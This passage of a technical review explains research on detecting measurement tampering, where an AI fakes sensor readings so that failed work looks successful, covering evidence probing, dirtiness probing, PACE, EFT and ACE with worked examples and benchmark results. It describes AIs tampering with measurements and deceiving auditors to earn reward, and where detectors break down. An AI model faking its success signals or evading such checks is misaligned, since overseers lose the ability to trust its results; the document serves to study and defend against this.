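The researchers also trained an entire model from scratch to predict the evidence labels, without first training it to predict measurements. Some versions reached a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. This is surprising because the added passage reveals the training label, so a model that relied only on the passage would have classified every training example correctly and still failed on the fakes.

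Roger and colleagues suggest that the earlier training on measurements causes the problem. To predict the measurements on untrusted stories, a model has to track whether the auditor will find evidence, and this changes what it learns next. In support of this, they took a model that had already learned to predict measurements and fine-tuned all its weights on the evidence labels, and it did about as well as the probe.

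If the explanation is right, training a model on measurements can strengthen the concept that misleads the detector. This is a problem for the general approach, because researchers hope the same training will teach the model what causes the measurements.

The researchers call the added passage quite unrealistic and say this variant might be impossible to solve even if detecting real tampering is possible. Real plans seldom describe how suspicious they will look. But a capable predictor might infer the same information, since predicting what an auditor will notice helps in forecasting the auditor's findings. Evidence probing could therefore get worse as predictors improve, at least where overseers' suspicions affect the measurements.

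### Dirtiness probing

Dirtiness probing makes no use of contradictions. The researchers take only examples whose measurements are all positive, and train a probe to separate the trusted ones from the untrusted ones. It minimises

average over trusted and untrusted positives of loss(*p*, *t*)

where *t* is 1 for a trusted example and 0 for an untrusted one. They exclude the negatives because these are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

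These labels don't distinguish real untrusted positives from fake ones, and most untrusted positives are real. The probe may still separate the two if the fakes differ more from the trusted examples than the real ones do, because it should then assign the fakes a higher probability of being outside the trusted set.

The vault example shows how this can work. Suppose the probe can detect only whether a program interferes with the sensors, and that only the 2,000 fake positives do so. It cannot distinguish between the other positives, of which 2,500 are trusted and 8,000 untrusted. About 24 per cent of these are trusted, so the best score it can give them is 0.24. None of the fake positives are trusted, so they get a score near 0. The probe therefore separates real from fake positives correctly, although 8,000 of its labels were unhelpful.

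If the probe can also tell easy programs from hard ones, it can fit its labels much better by giving every trusted program a score near 1 and every untrusted one a score near 0. But training then no longer favors ranking real positives above fake ones. Dirtiness probing therefore depends on the probe being unable to do its training task perfectly, and a larger model with a richer representation could make the method less effective.

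The researchers think it may matter a good deal that the probe reads the network at the point where it predicts the aggregated measurement. By then, the network may have discarded details that don't affect the readings, such as the style of a story. The unusual features that remain should be ones that affect the prediction, such as tampering with a sensor.

The probe would probably also give low scores to real positives that include a faked sensor, but the vault's validation set has none of those.

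### Erasing apparent success

A probe trained on the trusted set tends to rediscover the readings. Probing after concept erasure (PACE) tries to prevent this by removing information about the readings from the representation before training the probe on that set, in the hope that it will learn the truth instead. The idea came from intuitions that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt shared with the team.

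The method has three steps:

1. Average the representation *h* over all untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive. Do the same for untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction *d*, and divide *d* by its length to get *n*.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along this direction:

   *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *n*)*n*

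Here *h* · *n* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.
3. Train a probe on *h*′ to predict the aggregated measurement on the trusted set, using the same loss as the trusted-set probe.

After the second step, the apparent positives and negatives in the untrusted set have the same average representation. *LEACE* proves that, when this is true, no linear probe can predict the aggregated measurement on that set better than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier might still recover it.

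Roger and colleagues describe the erasure as removing this information from the trusted and untrusted sets, but their formula for *d* uses averages from only the untrusted set. This difference matters because if the averages also became equal on the trusted set, the theorem would apply there as well, and the probe in the third step would have nothing to learn. PACE works only because the erasure is incomplete on trusted examples.

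The two-dimensional picture shows why some information survives. Real positives are again at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, −1) and negatives at (−1, −1). Suppose 20 per cent of the untrusted positives are fake, as in the vault.

The average positive is at (1, 0.6), because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The average negative is at (−1, −1). The difference between them is *d* = (2, 1.6), which has a length of about 2.56, so *n* is about (0.78, 0.62).

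Erasing this direction leaves one axis, at right angles to it, which points along (−0.62, 0.78). The three kinds of example have these positions on it:

- real positives: −0.62 + 0.78 = +0.16
- negatives: 0.62 − 0.78 = −0.16
- fake positives: −0.62 − 0.78 = −1.41 (before rounding)

After the erasure, the apparent positives average 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × (−1.41), or −0.16. This equals the average of the negatives, as the theorem requires.

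On the trusted set, real positives are at +0.16 and negatives are at −0.16, so the probe is trained to give higher values higher scores. Fake positives are at −1.41, far below both, so the probe gives them the lowest scores even though its training data included none.

PACE helps most when appearance dominates the representation. In the earlier case where appearance was ten times as large as truth, the trusted-set probe left real and fake positives only 0.2 apart along its own direction. PACE puts them at about +0.20 and −1.79, ten times as far apart. When appearance and truth are the same size, PACE widens the gap only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.56.

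The picture is much simpler than a real representation. For example, it shows all negatives as alike, although some of the vault's untrusted negatives have one or two faked readings. Roger and colleagues offer a similar picture only as one way the data might cluster.

They also tried a different erasure, removing the direction used by a linear classifier that predicts the readings on the untrusted set, but it didn't work. In two dimensions this erasure looks better, because a classifier could predict the readings from appearance alone, and removing appearance would leave exactly the truth. It probably failed because a real network spreads information about the readings over many overlapping directions, so removing one classifier's direction leaves plenty for the next classifier to use. An older erasure method has to repeat this step, training a new classifier and removing its direction until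 prediction fails, whereas making the averages equal blocks all linear classifiers at once.

### Why PACE needs fakes

The signal that PACE learns from exists only because some of the untrusted positives are fake. Without fakes, appearance and truth always agree, and removing one removes the other. The same calculation for different shares of fakes gives:

| Share of untrusted positives that are fake | Real positives | Negatives | Fake positives |
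|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 5% | +0.04 | −0.04 | −1.41 |
| 20% | +0.16 | −0.16 | −1.41 |
| 50% | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Fake positives stay far from real ones throughout, but the gap between real positives and negatives changes with the share of fakes. The probe uses this gap to identify which end of the axis is good. With no fakes, the gap is zero and provides no signal. With 5 per cent fakes, it is 0.07, and the probe could easily fit some other difference between trusted positives and negatives, because the erasure has shrunk the useful signal but not the irrelevant ones.

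Experiments by Roger and colleagues fit this. When they varied the mix of real and fake positives in the vault's training data, PACE beat evidence probing and dirtiness probing where fakes were common relative to real positives, though both probing methods stayed accurate over the whole range.

This makes PACE risky to use alone, because overseers don't know what share of their apparent successes are fake, and they hope it is small. The researchers recommend either using a method that performs well whatever the share or combining PACE with evidence probing, since the two have different strengths.

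### Could a more careful erasure help?

Researchers who study concept erasure for other purposes have found the same loss of useful information. For example, an employer might want to erase gender from the representation of a CV before predicting the applicant's profession. Because some professions are strongly associated with gender, the erasure also harms the prediction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces an eraser that removes the unwanted concept while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label (how the two vary together).

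Using the eraser from Holsteg and colleagues probably wouldn't improve PACE. They also proved that if developers train a new linear probe after the erasure, without penalizing large weights, its predictions depend only on which direction was removed, not on how the eraser changes everything else. Their eraser removes the same direction as PACE does, so a new probe would make the same predictions. However, the Redwood training includes a mild penalty on large weights and stops after a few passes through the data, so small differences are possible.

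*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer parallel to tampering detection. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but it doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube. Tubes and diagnoses are strongly associated. The tube corresponds to apparent success, which PACE tries to erase, and the diagnosis corresponds to the truth.

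In their own two-dimensional example, erasing the tube makes the diagnosis groups overlap only where patients with both the condition and a tube meet patients with neither. In the vault, these patients correspond to real positives and ordinary negatives, which make up the whole trusted set. Real and fake positives look the same, so the erasure leaves them well apart. PACE therefore preserves the difference between real and fake positives, which the overseers care about, but weakens the difference it has to learn from.

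He and colleagues proved that when the two labels are associated, this kind of erasure can't hide the tube both among all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it destroys all linear information about the diagnosis. Similarly, in the vault example, appearance can still be read after the erasure among programs without a diamond, since the fakes are at −1.41 and the ordinary negatives at −0.16. However, the proof assumes that all four combinations of labels occur, and a safe diamond with a negative reading is rare in tampering data.

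Their solution is to erase the tube separately within each diagnosis group, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on the X-rays. In the vault, this would mean comparing fake positives with ordinary negatives, since neither has a diamond. The difference between (1, −1) and (−1, −1) is only in appearance, so erasing it would leave only the truth. But the overseers would need to know which of the untrusted positives are fake to compute that difference.

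## Detectors made by retraining the model

A probe can only use what the measurement predictor already represents in a simple form. Two other methods train the network itself so that one of its outputs becomes the detector. Exclusion fine-tuning (EFT) repeats all but one part of the predictor's original training. ACE, which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, trains two classifiers that must agree on the trusted set and disagree on part of the untrusted set.

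### One diamond and three clues

EFT, which Roger and colleagues developed with Paul Christiano's help, depends on a guess about how the predictor works. They suppose that the network first computes whether the diamond is still in the vault, and that it also detects "tampering clues", such as a line of code that overwrites the function that reports shine. They suppose it then combines the two kinds of information to predict each reading.

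This can be drawn as a circuit of yes-or-no values. Let *D* be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be 1 if the program fakes the shine, hardness and text readings respectively. The forecasts are then:

- shine = *D* OR *c*₁
- hardness = *D* OR *c*₂
- text = *D* OR *c*₃

All three forecasts use *D*, while each clue affects only one of them. *D* is the shared cause from the tractability argument, and the blog post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes EFT as relying on such a "diamond" variable. With a real positive, *D* turns on all three forecasts. With a fake positive, *D* is 0 and each clue turns on its own forecast. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can use the predictor's outputs to distinguish real positives from fake ones.

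The predictor also forecasts the aggregated measurement, and it may compute this separately. Suppose the aggregated forecast has one link from *D* and another from a part of the network that switches on when all three clues are present:

all positive = *D* OR (*c*₁ AND *c*₂ AND *c*₃)

Without the second link, the aggregated forecast would equal *D*, and the overseers would have a diamond detector. EFT tries to remove the link by training the aggregated forecast only on examples where the link isn't needed.

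Only fake positives require that link. The overseers can't pick them out, but they know every fake positive is among the untrusted examples whose readings are all positive. EFT therefore stops training the aggregated forecast on that whole group, but still trains the individual forecasts on it, so the clues stay linked to the individual readings.

In the vault, 15,000 of the 25,000 training programs still count towards the aggregated forecast. These are the 5,000 trusted programs and the 10,000 untrusted ones with at least one negative reading. The other 10,000 count only towards the individual forecasts. If *p*₀ is the aggregated forecast and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the individual ones, training minimises the sum of two averages:

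- over trusted examples and untrusted negatives: loss(*p*₀, *a*) + loss(*p*₁, *m*₁) + loss(*p*₂, *m*₂) + loss(*p*₃, *m*₃)
- over untrusted positives: loss(*p*₁, *m*₁) + loss(*p*₂, *m*₂) + loss(*p*₃, *m*₃)

### Three versions of the rule

This is a corrected version of the method, because Roger and colleagues describe it in three incompatible ways. In the main text, they withhold the aggregated loss on untrusted examples where the aggregated measurement is *negative*, which is the reverse of the rule above. Their formula trains the aggregated forecast on those negatives, but its second half lists the same negatives again, so the untrusted positives never appear. In the appendix, they withhold the loss on the untrusted positives.

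The appendix must be right, because under the rule in the main text, the 2,000 fake positives would stay in the aggregated training with the label "all positive", which would strengthen the link that EFT is supposed to remove. The first half of the formula also matches the appendix. The second half makes sense if the symbol for untrusted negatives is a misprint for the symbol for untrusted positives. The final version of the paper still contains the mistake, so anyone who implements EFT from the main text alone will build the wrong method.

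### Two circuits with the same outputs

EFT can fail even if the network does compute *D* and the three clues. The network might not have a direct link from *D* to the aggregated forecast. It might instead combine its own forecasts of the readings:

all positive = shine AND hardness AND text

The table compares the two circuits after EFT, assuming that training removes every unnecessary link. Clues and readings are listed in the order shine, hardness, text.

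| Program | *D* | Clues | Readings | Aggregated label in training | Direct-link circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | 1 | 000 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted, diamond stolen | 0 | 000 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted, diamond stolen, two readings faked | 0 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted, diamond safe | 1 | 000 | 111 | Withheld | 1 | 1 |
| Untrusted, diamond stolen, all readings faked | 0 | 111 | 111 | Withheld | 0 | 1 |

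Only the first three rows train the aggregated forecast. In the direct-link circuit, the link from the three clues is inactive in those rows, so the network can lose the link without making any more errors. If it does, the aggregated forecast is 0 for the fake positive in the last row, and the detector catches it.

Retraining preserves the AND circuit because the network needs the clues to forecast individual readings on untrusted programs and the AND to get the aggregated forecast right on trusted ones. The network therefore still gives the fake positive a 1. Roger and colleagues give this circuit as a case where their method fails.

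Before EFT, the two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. This follows from a rule of Boolean logic:

(*D* OR *c*₁) AND (*D* OR *c*₂) AND (*D* OR *c*₃) = *D* OR (*c*₁ AND *c*₂ AND *c*₃)

A developer therefore can't tell from the predictor's forecasts which circuit it uses. The AND circuit is also quite plausible, because the predictor forecasts the individual readings earlier in the text, and a language model can reuse earlier results when it reaches the end.

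The direct-link circuit has a problem too. Training changes a link in proportion to its effect on the errors, and a link that is never active has no effect. So if the predictor already has the link from the three clues, EFT has no particular tendency to remove it. In their main text, Roger and colleagues hope the network never creates the link, while in their appendix they hope it will "decay" during further fine-tuning. It's easier to believe that training won't create a useless link than that it will remove an existing one, especially as the Redwood training penalises large weights only mildly.

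### The simpler variant

Roger and colleagues tested their explanation with an ablation, which removes part of a method to see whether it matters. They dropped the second half of the loss, so the fine-tuning didn't use the untrusted positives. On the vault, this variant had a Real vs Fake AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 for full EFT.

According to the explanation, the untrusted positives keep the clues connected to the individual readings while the aggregated forecast loses its connection to them. Removing these positives should therefore have made the method perform worse. It didn't, so Roger and colleagues conclude that their explanation probably doesn't account for the method's fairly good performance on the vault.

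They don't offer another explanation, but the remaining training data suggest one. About 3,000 of the 15,000 programs have contradictory readings, and every one of these has an aggregated label of 0. Training on them could teach the network to lower its aggregated forecast whenever it finds a clue. Suppose its score is 6 points for a diamond, minus 2 for each clue, minus 3:

- safe diamond, no clues: +3
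- stolen diamond, no clues: −3
- stolen diamond, two readings faked: −7
- stolen diamond, all three readings faked: −9

This rule fits all the training labels and gives fake positives the lowest score. If the network learns something like it, EFT is similar to evidence probing, and it exploits the contradictions left by failed tampering instead of the shared cause it was designed for. The results on the stories dataset count against this idea, because the contradictions there are informative and evidence probing did well, but EFT did badly.

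### Two rules that fit every label

Unlike EFT, which was designed for measurement tampering, ACE is a general method for the harder kind of spurious correlation, where a shortcut and the intended rule agree on every labelled example. Roger and colleagues had encouraged researchers to try such methods on their datasets, and Daniels and colleagues did so.

ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Daniels and colleagues describe it as patent pending. Aligned AI, a company where two of them work, partly funded the research, and the US National Institute on Aging also supported it. The commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though the paper openly reports that evidence probing beat ACE on both tampering datasets.

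A single classifier trained on the trusted set could learn to track the diamond, the readings or some mixture. ACE trains a network with two output classifiers, called heads, in the hope that one will track the diamond and the other the readings. Both heads have to get the trusted labels right, but they could both do that by learning the same rule, so training also has to make their predictions differ on the untrusted set.

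DivDis, an older method, takes the same approach. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate it in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier head could recognise the animal and another the background, and both would be right every time. If the developer also has unlabelled photographs that include cows in the desert, the developer can train the heads to give different answers on those. A person then labels one such photograph to show which head recognises animals.

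The obvious way to separate the heads is to reward them for giving opposite answers. Lee and colleagues point out that this can fail, because a head that always outputs the opposite of another on the unlabelled set may rely on exactly the same features. They instead make the heads' answers statistically independent, by minimising their mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other:

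*I* = sum over all pairs of answers of *P*(*y*₁, *y*₂) × log[*P*(*y*₁, *y*₂) / (*P*(*y*₁)*P*(*y*₂))]

Here *P*(*y*₁, *y*₂) is the share of unlabelled examples on which the first head outputs *y*₁ and the second outputs *y*₂. If the outputs are independent, *P*(*y*₁, *y*₂) equals *P*(*y*₁)*P*(*y*₂), so every logarithm is zero and *I* is zero. The full objective adds this penalty to the heads' ordinary loss on labelled examples. It can also include a term that stops a head from giving the same output for the whole unlabelled set.

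Lee and colleagues usually choose between the heads by having a person label the examples on which the heads differ most. They used 16 labels in most experiments, and in some cases one was enough. For tampering, needing even one label is a problem, because the examples on which the heads differ most are likely to be the programs that the overseers can't judge.

### Why independence is the wrong target

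Truth and appearance are also far from independent. In the vault's untrusted set, the diamond is almost never there when a reading is negative. The table compares the approximate actual shares with those that independence would require, given the same overall frequencies of diamonds and perfect readings.

| | Actual share | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, all readings positive | 40% | 20% |
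| Diamond gone, all readings positive | 10% | 30% |
| Diamond there, some reading negative | 0% | 20% |
| Diamond gone, some reading negative | 50% | 30% |

The two correct rules disagree on 10 per cent of these programs, but independent answers would disagree on 50 per cent. A correct pair of heads would have a mutual information of about 0.61 bits, which DivDis would penalise. To avoid the penalty, the heads would have to disagree on many programs where the correct rules agree, including some where the diamond is safe even though a reading is negative.

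Daniels and colleagues call the share of unlabelled examples on which the two concepts disagree the *mix rate*. They prove that the DivDis penalty is smallest for the correct pair only at one mix rate, which is 50 per cent for the vault's proportions. D-BAT, another method, rewards disagreement on every unlabelled example, so the correct pair is best only if the mix rate is 100 per cent. A penalty with the wrong target can still be useful if its weight is small enough, and DivDis beat the simple baselines on the tampering datasets.

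### Disagreeing on a chosen few

ACE requires disagreement only on a limited number of examples. Let *p* be the first head's probability that the diamond is there and *q* the second head's probability that the readings are all positive. For each batch of untrusted examples, training goes as follows:

1. Compute (1 − *p*)*q* for every example, which is the probability that the first head answers no and the second yes. Compute *p*(1 − *q*) for the opposite disagreement.
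2. Find the *k* examples with the highest value of (1 − *p*)*q*, and the *k* with the highest value of *p*(1 − *q*).
3. Adjust the network to make the heads more confident in these disagreements, by reducing

   average over the first group of [−ln(1 − *p*) − ln *q*] + average over the second group of [−ln *p* − ln(1 − *q*)]

4. Rank the examples again in the next batch.

This is called a top-*k* loss. The trusted examples also contribute their ordinary loss, and developers can weight the two parts differently. Untrusted examples outside the two groups add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them.

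The developer sets *k* through a lower bound on the mix rate. If at least 10 per cent of the examples should produce a certain kind of disagreement, *k* is 10 per cent of the batch size, rounded down. The bound starts at zero and rises gradually during training, which gives the heads time to learn the trusted labels.

The heads start from different random weights, so they differ slightly at first. ACE finds the examples where they differ most and increases the difference. Making the heads more confident about an example also moves their decision boundaries away from it, towards regions with few examples. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume human concepts tend to divide the data along these sparse regions. Different animals and different backgrounds, for instance, should form fairly distinct clusters, with few pictures halfway between a cow and a camel.

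### Ten programs

For tampering, Daniels and colleagues use only the first kind of disagreement. An AI might fake readings when the diamond is gone, but it has little reason to make a safe diamond look stolen. The first head therefore learns to answer no on some examples where the second answers yes. This one-sided disagreement also makes clear which head is the detector, so nobody has to label untrusted examples.

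Suppose the batch contains ten untrusted programs and the lower bound is 10 per cent, so that *k* is 1. The numbers below are invented:

| Program | *p* (diamond there) | *q* (readings all positive) | (1 − *p*)*q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.32** |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
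| 7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Both heads give "yes" a probability above 0.5 on program 4, but that program has the highest probability of a disagreement. Its loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.8, or 1.14. If training moves *p* down to 0.3 and *q* up to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.46. The other nine programs have no effect on this step.

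If program 4 steals the diamond and fakes the readings, the first head has to learn a feature that distinguishes this program from those with a real diamond, while still getting every trusted label right. The absence of the diamond is one such feature, and a head that learns it will also detect other fakes. But if program 4 is only long and confusing, the first head may learn to answer no to confusing programs, and the two heads will then disagree on confusing programs instead of tampered ones.

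A lower bound that is too high can force mistakes. Suppose program 4 is the only fake among the ten. With a bound of 10 per cent, a perfect pair of heads has no loss, because it disagrees on program 4 and ACE requires only one disagreement. With a bound of 30 per cent, ACE requires two more. A perfect pair has a large loss on those two, so training pushes it away from the right answer.

The one-sided version can tolerate some examples that don't fit its assumption. In the generated stories, hackers sometimes hide an AI's success, so the money is there even though a measurement is negative. ACE neither encourages nor penalises this kind of disagreement.

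### Choosing the lower bound

Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of heads has the lowest possible loss exactly when the lower bounds don't exceed the true rates of disagreement. This is much less demanding than DivDis's requirement, since the true rates can be anywhere above the bounds. But it doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, because other pairs can also reach a loss of zero, for example by confidently disagreeing about the most confusing programs.

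They tested the effect of the bound on six picture, text and toy datasets, each with two concepts that agree on all labelled examples. In one dataset, the labelled pictures show a handwritten 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, and some unlabelled pictures show the opposite pairs. They varied the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. ACE with a 10 per cent bound was the best method at a mix rate of 10 per cent, but got worse as the rate rose. With a 50 per cent bound, it was the best method at rates of 50 per cent and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis had its own best results at 50 per cent and D-BAT had its best at 100 per cent, which is consistent with the proofs.

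For tampering, Daniels and colleagues used the 10 per cent bound. This suits the two datasets they chose, since fake positives make up 10 per cent of the vault's untrusted set and about 15 per cent of the untrusted stories. It would be too high for the functions dataset (5 per cent) and the text dataset (about 3 per cent), but they didn't test ACE on either. An overseer wouldn't know these shares, and would have little basis for choosing 10 per cent over 1 per cent.

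A bound that holds for the whole dataset can also fail in a single batch, which the proof does not address. The picture and text experiments used batches of 64 unlabelled examples. At that size, a 10 per cent bound requires six disagreements per batch. If 10 per cent of all programs are fake, about 37 per cent of random batches will contain fewer than six fakes, and ACE will then train for disagreement on at least one program where the correct rules agree.

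Developers might be able to estimate the bound by training ACE with several bounds and measuring its loss on held-out examples, which requires no labels for the untrusted ones. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true rate, and then rise. Daniels and colleagues found this signal very strong on artificial pictures and moderately strong on realistic ones. However, they decided how large a rise should count by using the true rates and test results, which nobody will have for a real case of tampering.

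Rare tampering is even harder for ACE. In a batch of 64, any bound below about 1.6 per cent rounds down to zero examples, so the top-*k* loss would have no effect. Larger batches would help, but developers hope that successful tampering will be very rare, which would leave ACE few examples to learn from.

### Doing without failed tampering

ACE ignores the untrusted measurements, so developers could use it even if every attempt at tampering succeeded. In that case, evidence probing would have no contradictory examples to train on. Daniels and colleagues suggest ACE for cases where an AI is too sophisticated to leave traces of failed attempts.

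The description of ACE as working without untrusted measurements may need a qualification. Detectors in the benchmark start from the measurement predictor, which was already trained on those measurements. If ACE also started from it, the untrusted measurements had shaped the network before ACE training began, even though ACE's own loss didn't use them. This doesn't affect the point about failed tampering, because developers could also train a predictor on data where all the tampering succeeded.

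ACE also suits overseers who have no ground truth, because they can choose its training settings without labelled untrusted examples. Daniels and colleagues chose the settings by the total loss on held-out trusted and untrusted examples. In the picture and text experiments, this loss was almost perfectly correlated with ACE's accuracy on the true labels. For DivDis, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate.

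The drawback of ignoring the untrusted measurements is that the second head has to predict whether the readings will all be positive, even though the overseers already know. They could instead train that head on the actual readings and look for disagreements only among programs whose readings are all positive. In the ten-program example, this would probably rule out programs 7 to 10 and might settle whether program 6 is a candidate.

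Daniels and colleagues tested a similar change by training ACE on pictures of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. In one version, both heads learned from the bird labels. In the other, the second head learned from background labels instead. With the 10 per cent bound, the background labels raised accuracy on backgrounds from 74 to 90 per cent, but accuracy on birds stayed at about 88 per cent. This suggests that training the second head on the actual readings might make it much better at recognising apparent success without making the first head any better at finding the diamond.

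## How well the detectors performed

Roger and colleagues found that evidence probing was the best detector on the vault, the stories and the text dataset, where it beat the simple baselines. On the fourth dataset, the functions, it lost to those baselines, and nothing else they tried beat them either. EFT helped only on the vault.

The 2023 paper shows most of its scores as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers. The table therefore gives a Real vs Fake AUROC where the paper's text states one, and otherwise gives the paper's assessment in words. The 0.86 for the stories comes from Daniels and colleagues, who quote it from the 2023 results and may have read it off the chart.

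| Method | Vault | Stories | Text properties | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | Worse than four methods | Useless or backwards | Worse than two methods | Best without true labels |
| Trusted-set probe | No reported gain | Well below 0.5 | No reported gain | Worse than baselines |
| Evidence probing | 0.93 | 0.86 (quoted) | Best, clearly above baselines | Worse than baselines |
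| Dirtiness probing | 0.91 | Above baselines | Above baselines | Worse than baselines |
| PACE | About 0.90 (inferred) | Above baselines | No reported gain | Worse than baselines |
| EFT | 0.89 | Fails | Fails | Worse than baselines |
| Ground-truth probe | Above every detector | Almost 1 | Well above every detector | Low, but well above baselines |

The PACE figure for the vault is an inference. Roger and colleagues report that PACE's average was higher than EFT's and that evidence probing and dirtiness probing were the two best methods there, so PACE's must be between 0.89 and 0.91. The stated figures are also approximate. Daniels and colleagues give 0.95 for evidence probing on the vault instead of 0.93. The 0.93 figure comes from a passage about thresholds and may describe one variant of the dataset, while 0.95 may be the average over all eight.

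On the stories, detectors trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature separates real from fake positives, but in the opposite direction from what the detectors learned on the trusted stories. For example, a careful, detailed plan may be a good sign in a simple trusted story, but in the untrusted stories the most careful plans may belong to the AIs that deceive the auditor, because fooling three separate checks takes a lot of preparation.

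The central difficulty in detecting measurement tampering is that the overseer has no labelled examples of tampering. Without any, the overseer can't find out that a detector is backwards and that reversing it would turn a score of 0.3 into 0.7.

### Choosing a threshold without labels

Roger and colleagues tried to set a threshold for rejecting examples on the vault, using evidence probing and dirtiness probing. They modelled the scores of the apparent successes as a mixture of two bell curves, assuming that the lower curve was the fakes and the upper one the real positives. They set a threshold meant to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. It let through 3.8 per cent with evidence probing and 3.5 per cent with dirtiness probing.

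That result is encouraging because the method needs no true labels. They warn that the method could be harder to apply to real data, where several kinds of tampering might produce several clusters of scores. It should also be harder to apply when fakes are rare, because their small cluster can disappear into the tail of the larger one.

The same threshold also rejects some real positives. If the scores for real and fake positives formed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that caught 95 per cent of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real positives. If an AI produced 1,000 apparent successes, 200 of them fake, the detector would pass about 540 real ones and 10 fakes, cutting the share of fakes from 20 per cent to just under 2 per cent.

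This might be a good tradeoff for training an AI. The AI loses some reward it had earned, but it learns that tampering is seldom rewarded. The tradeoff is worse if the rejected third consists mostly of unusual solutions, because training would then teach the AI to avoid them.

### Close to the ceiling or not?

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the vault detectors come to the ground-truth probe. In their results section, they write that none of the four successful methods comes close, but their summary table lists all four as coming close. In their discussion, they describe the best methods as "almost matching" ground-truth probes on both the vault and the stories.

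For the vault, evidence probing scores 0.93. No probe can score above 1, so it trails the ground-truth probe by at most 0.07. Since guessing scores 0.5, evidence probing covers at least 86 per cent of the distance from chance to the ground-truth probe's score. The gap looks much larger when measured in errors. A score of 0.93 means ranking 7 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. If the ground-truth probe scored 0.99, it would get 1 per cent wrong, and evidence probing would make seven times as many errors.

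Mistakes are the better measure here, because an AI in training can exploit whatever the detector misses. The less flattering description is therefore more accurate, although the four methods are still a big improvement on the baselines.

"Almost matching" is wrong for the stories. The ground-truth probe is nearly perfect there, while a score of 0.86 means one pair in seven is in the wrong order. Roger and colleagues call evidence probing "far from perfect" on this dataset in their summary table. Their blog post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, is also more cautious than the discussion section. It describes evidence probing as likely to be useful in practice but not robust, because it doesn't come close to the ground-truth probe on most of the datasets.

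The vault's ceiling also varies with the probe's learning rate. More training at the ordinary rate would not have raised it, since the probe's AUROC stopped improving after the second of five passes through the data.

### New tricks, scrambled code and weaker models

The vault is the only dataset that Roger and colleagues could vary cheaply, so nearly all their robustness checks use it.

In a test that varied how many of the training examples were fake, evidence probing and dirtiness probing stayed accurate throughout, while PACE performed best only when there were many fakes. This favours the two probes in practice, because an overseer doesn't know how common tampering is.

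The researchers also tested the detectors on the quarter of the hard actions that were missing from a variant's training data. They first used programs that could include these actions, then programs built only from them. The scores were similar to those on familiar actions.

This is good evidence that the detectors did not just memorise particular tricks. Roger and colleagues suggest that such detectors might also catch new kinds of failure after an AI is deployed, but they left a proper study of that for later. The unseen templates were not very different from the training ones, though. The same people wrote them for the same simple setting of vaults and shiny objects, and holding out a random quarter will usually leave tricks similar to each missing one in the training data. If an AI invented a new way to tamper, it might differ much more.

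All the methods did worse on the three Pythia models than on CodeGen, which was trained on much more code. The results also depended heavily on which templates a variant left out, so the same method could do well on one set of tricks and badly on another.

Size cannot fully explain the difference, because the largest of these Pythia models is bigger than the CodeGen model with 350 million weights, yet detectors built on it were less reliable. The Pythia model also predicted the readings nearly as well, so a developer who looked only at those predictions would have little warning of the problem.

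Scrambling the programs into single letters barely affected the detectors' scores. The predictor's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94 for the aggregated measurement and from 0.93 to 0.92 for individual measurements. Such small drops are surprising because the researchers had also removed the fixed opening of each program, which defines a diamond and the functions that measure shine and hardness.

The result weakens the analogy with a capable AI that understands what its code does. It also doesn't explain why models with little exposure to code do so much worse if knowledge of Python hardly matters. One possible but untested explanation is that training on code teaches a more general skill, such as keeping track of what each symbol currently refers to, that still works when the alphabet changes.

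Results with CodeGen also differed noticeably across the eight variants. Scores on the variants were somewhat correlated across methods, which suggests that some sets of tricks are harder for every method to detect. EFT had a lower average than PACE but seemed steadier from one variant to the next. An overseer facing a single AI with a single set of tricks might reasonably prefer the steadier method, because a high average across variants doesn't guarantee good performance on any one of them.

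Training the finished measurement predictor further on the trusted set alone worked slightly better than training a fresh model on that set. The researchers had expected almost no effect, because a good predictor already gets the trusted readings right, which leaves little for the extra training to correct.

### The 2025 rerun

Daniels and colleagues repeated evidence probing on the vault and the stories in 2025, averaging over eight random seeds. Their scores were much higher than those they quote from the original experiments. The last two columns show estimates of how many real positives a developer would lose by catching 95 per cent of the fakes, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

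| Dataset | 2023 AUROC, as quoted | 2025 AUROC | Real positives lost, 2023 | Real positives lost, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
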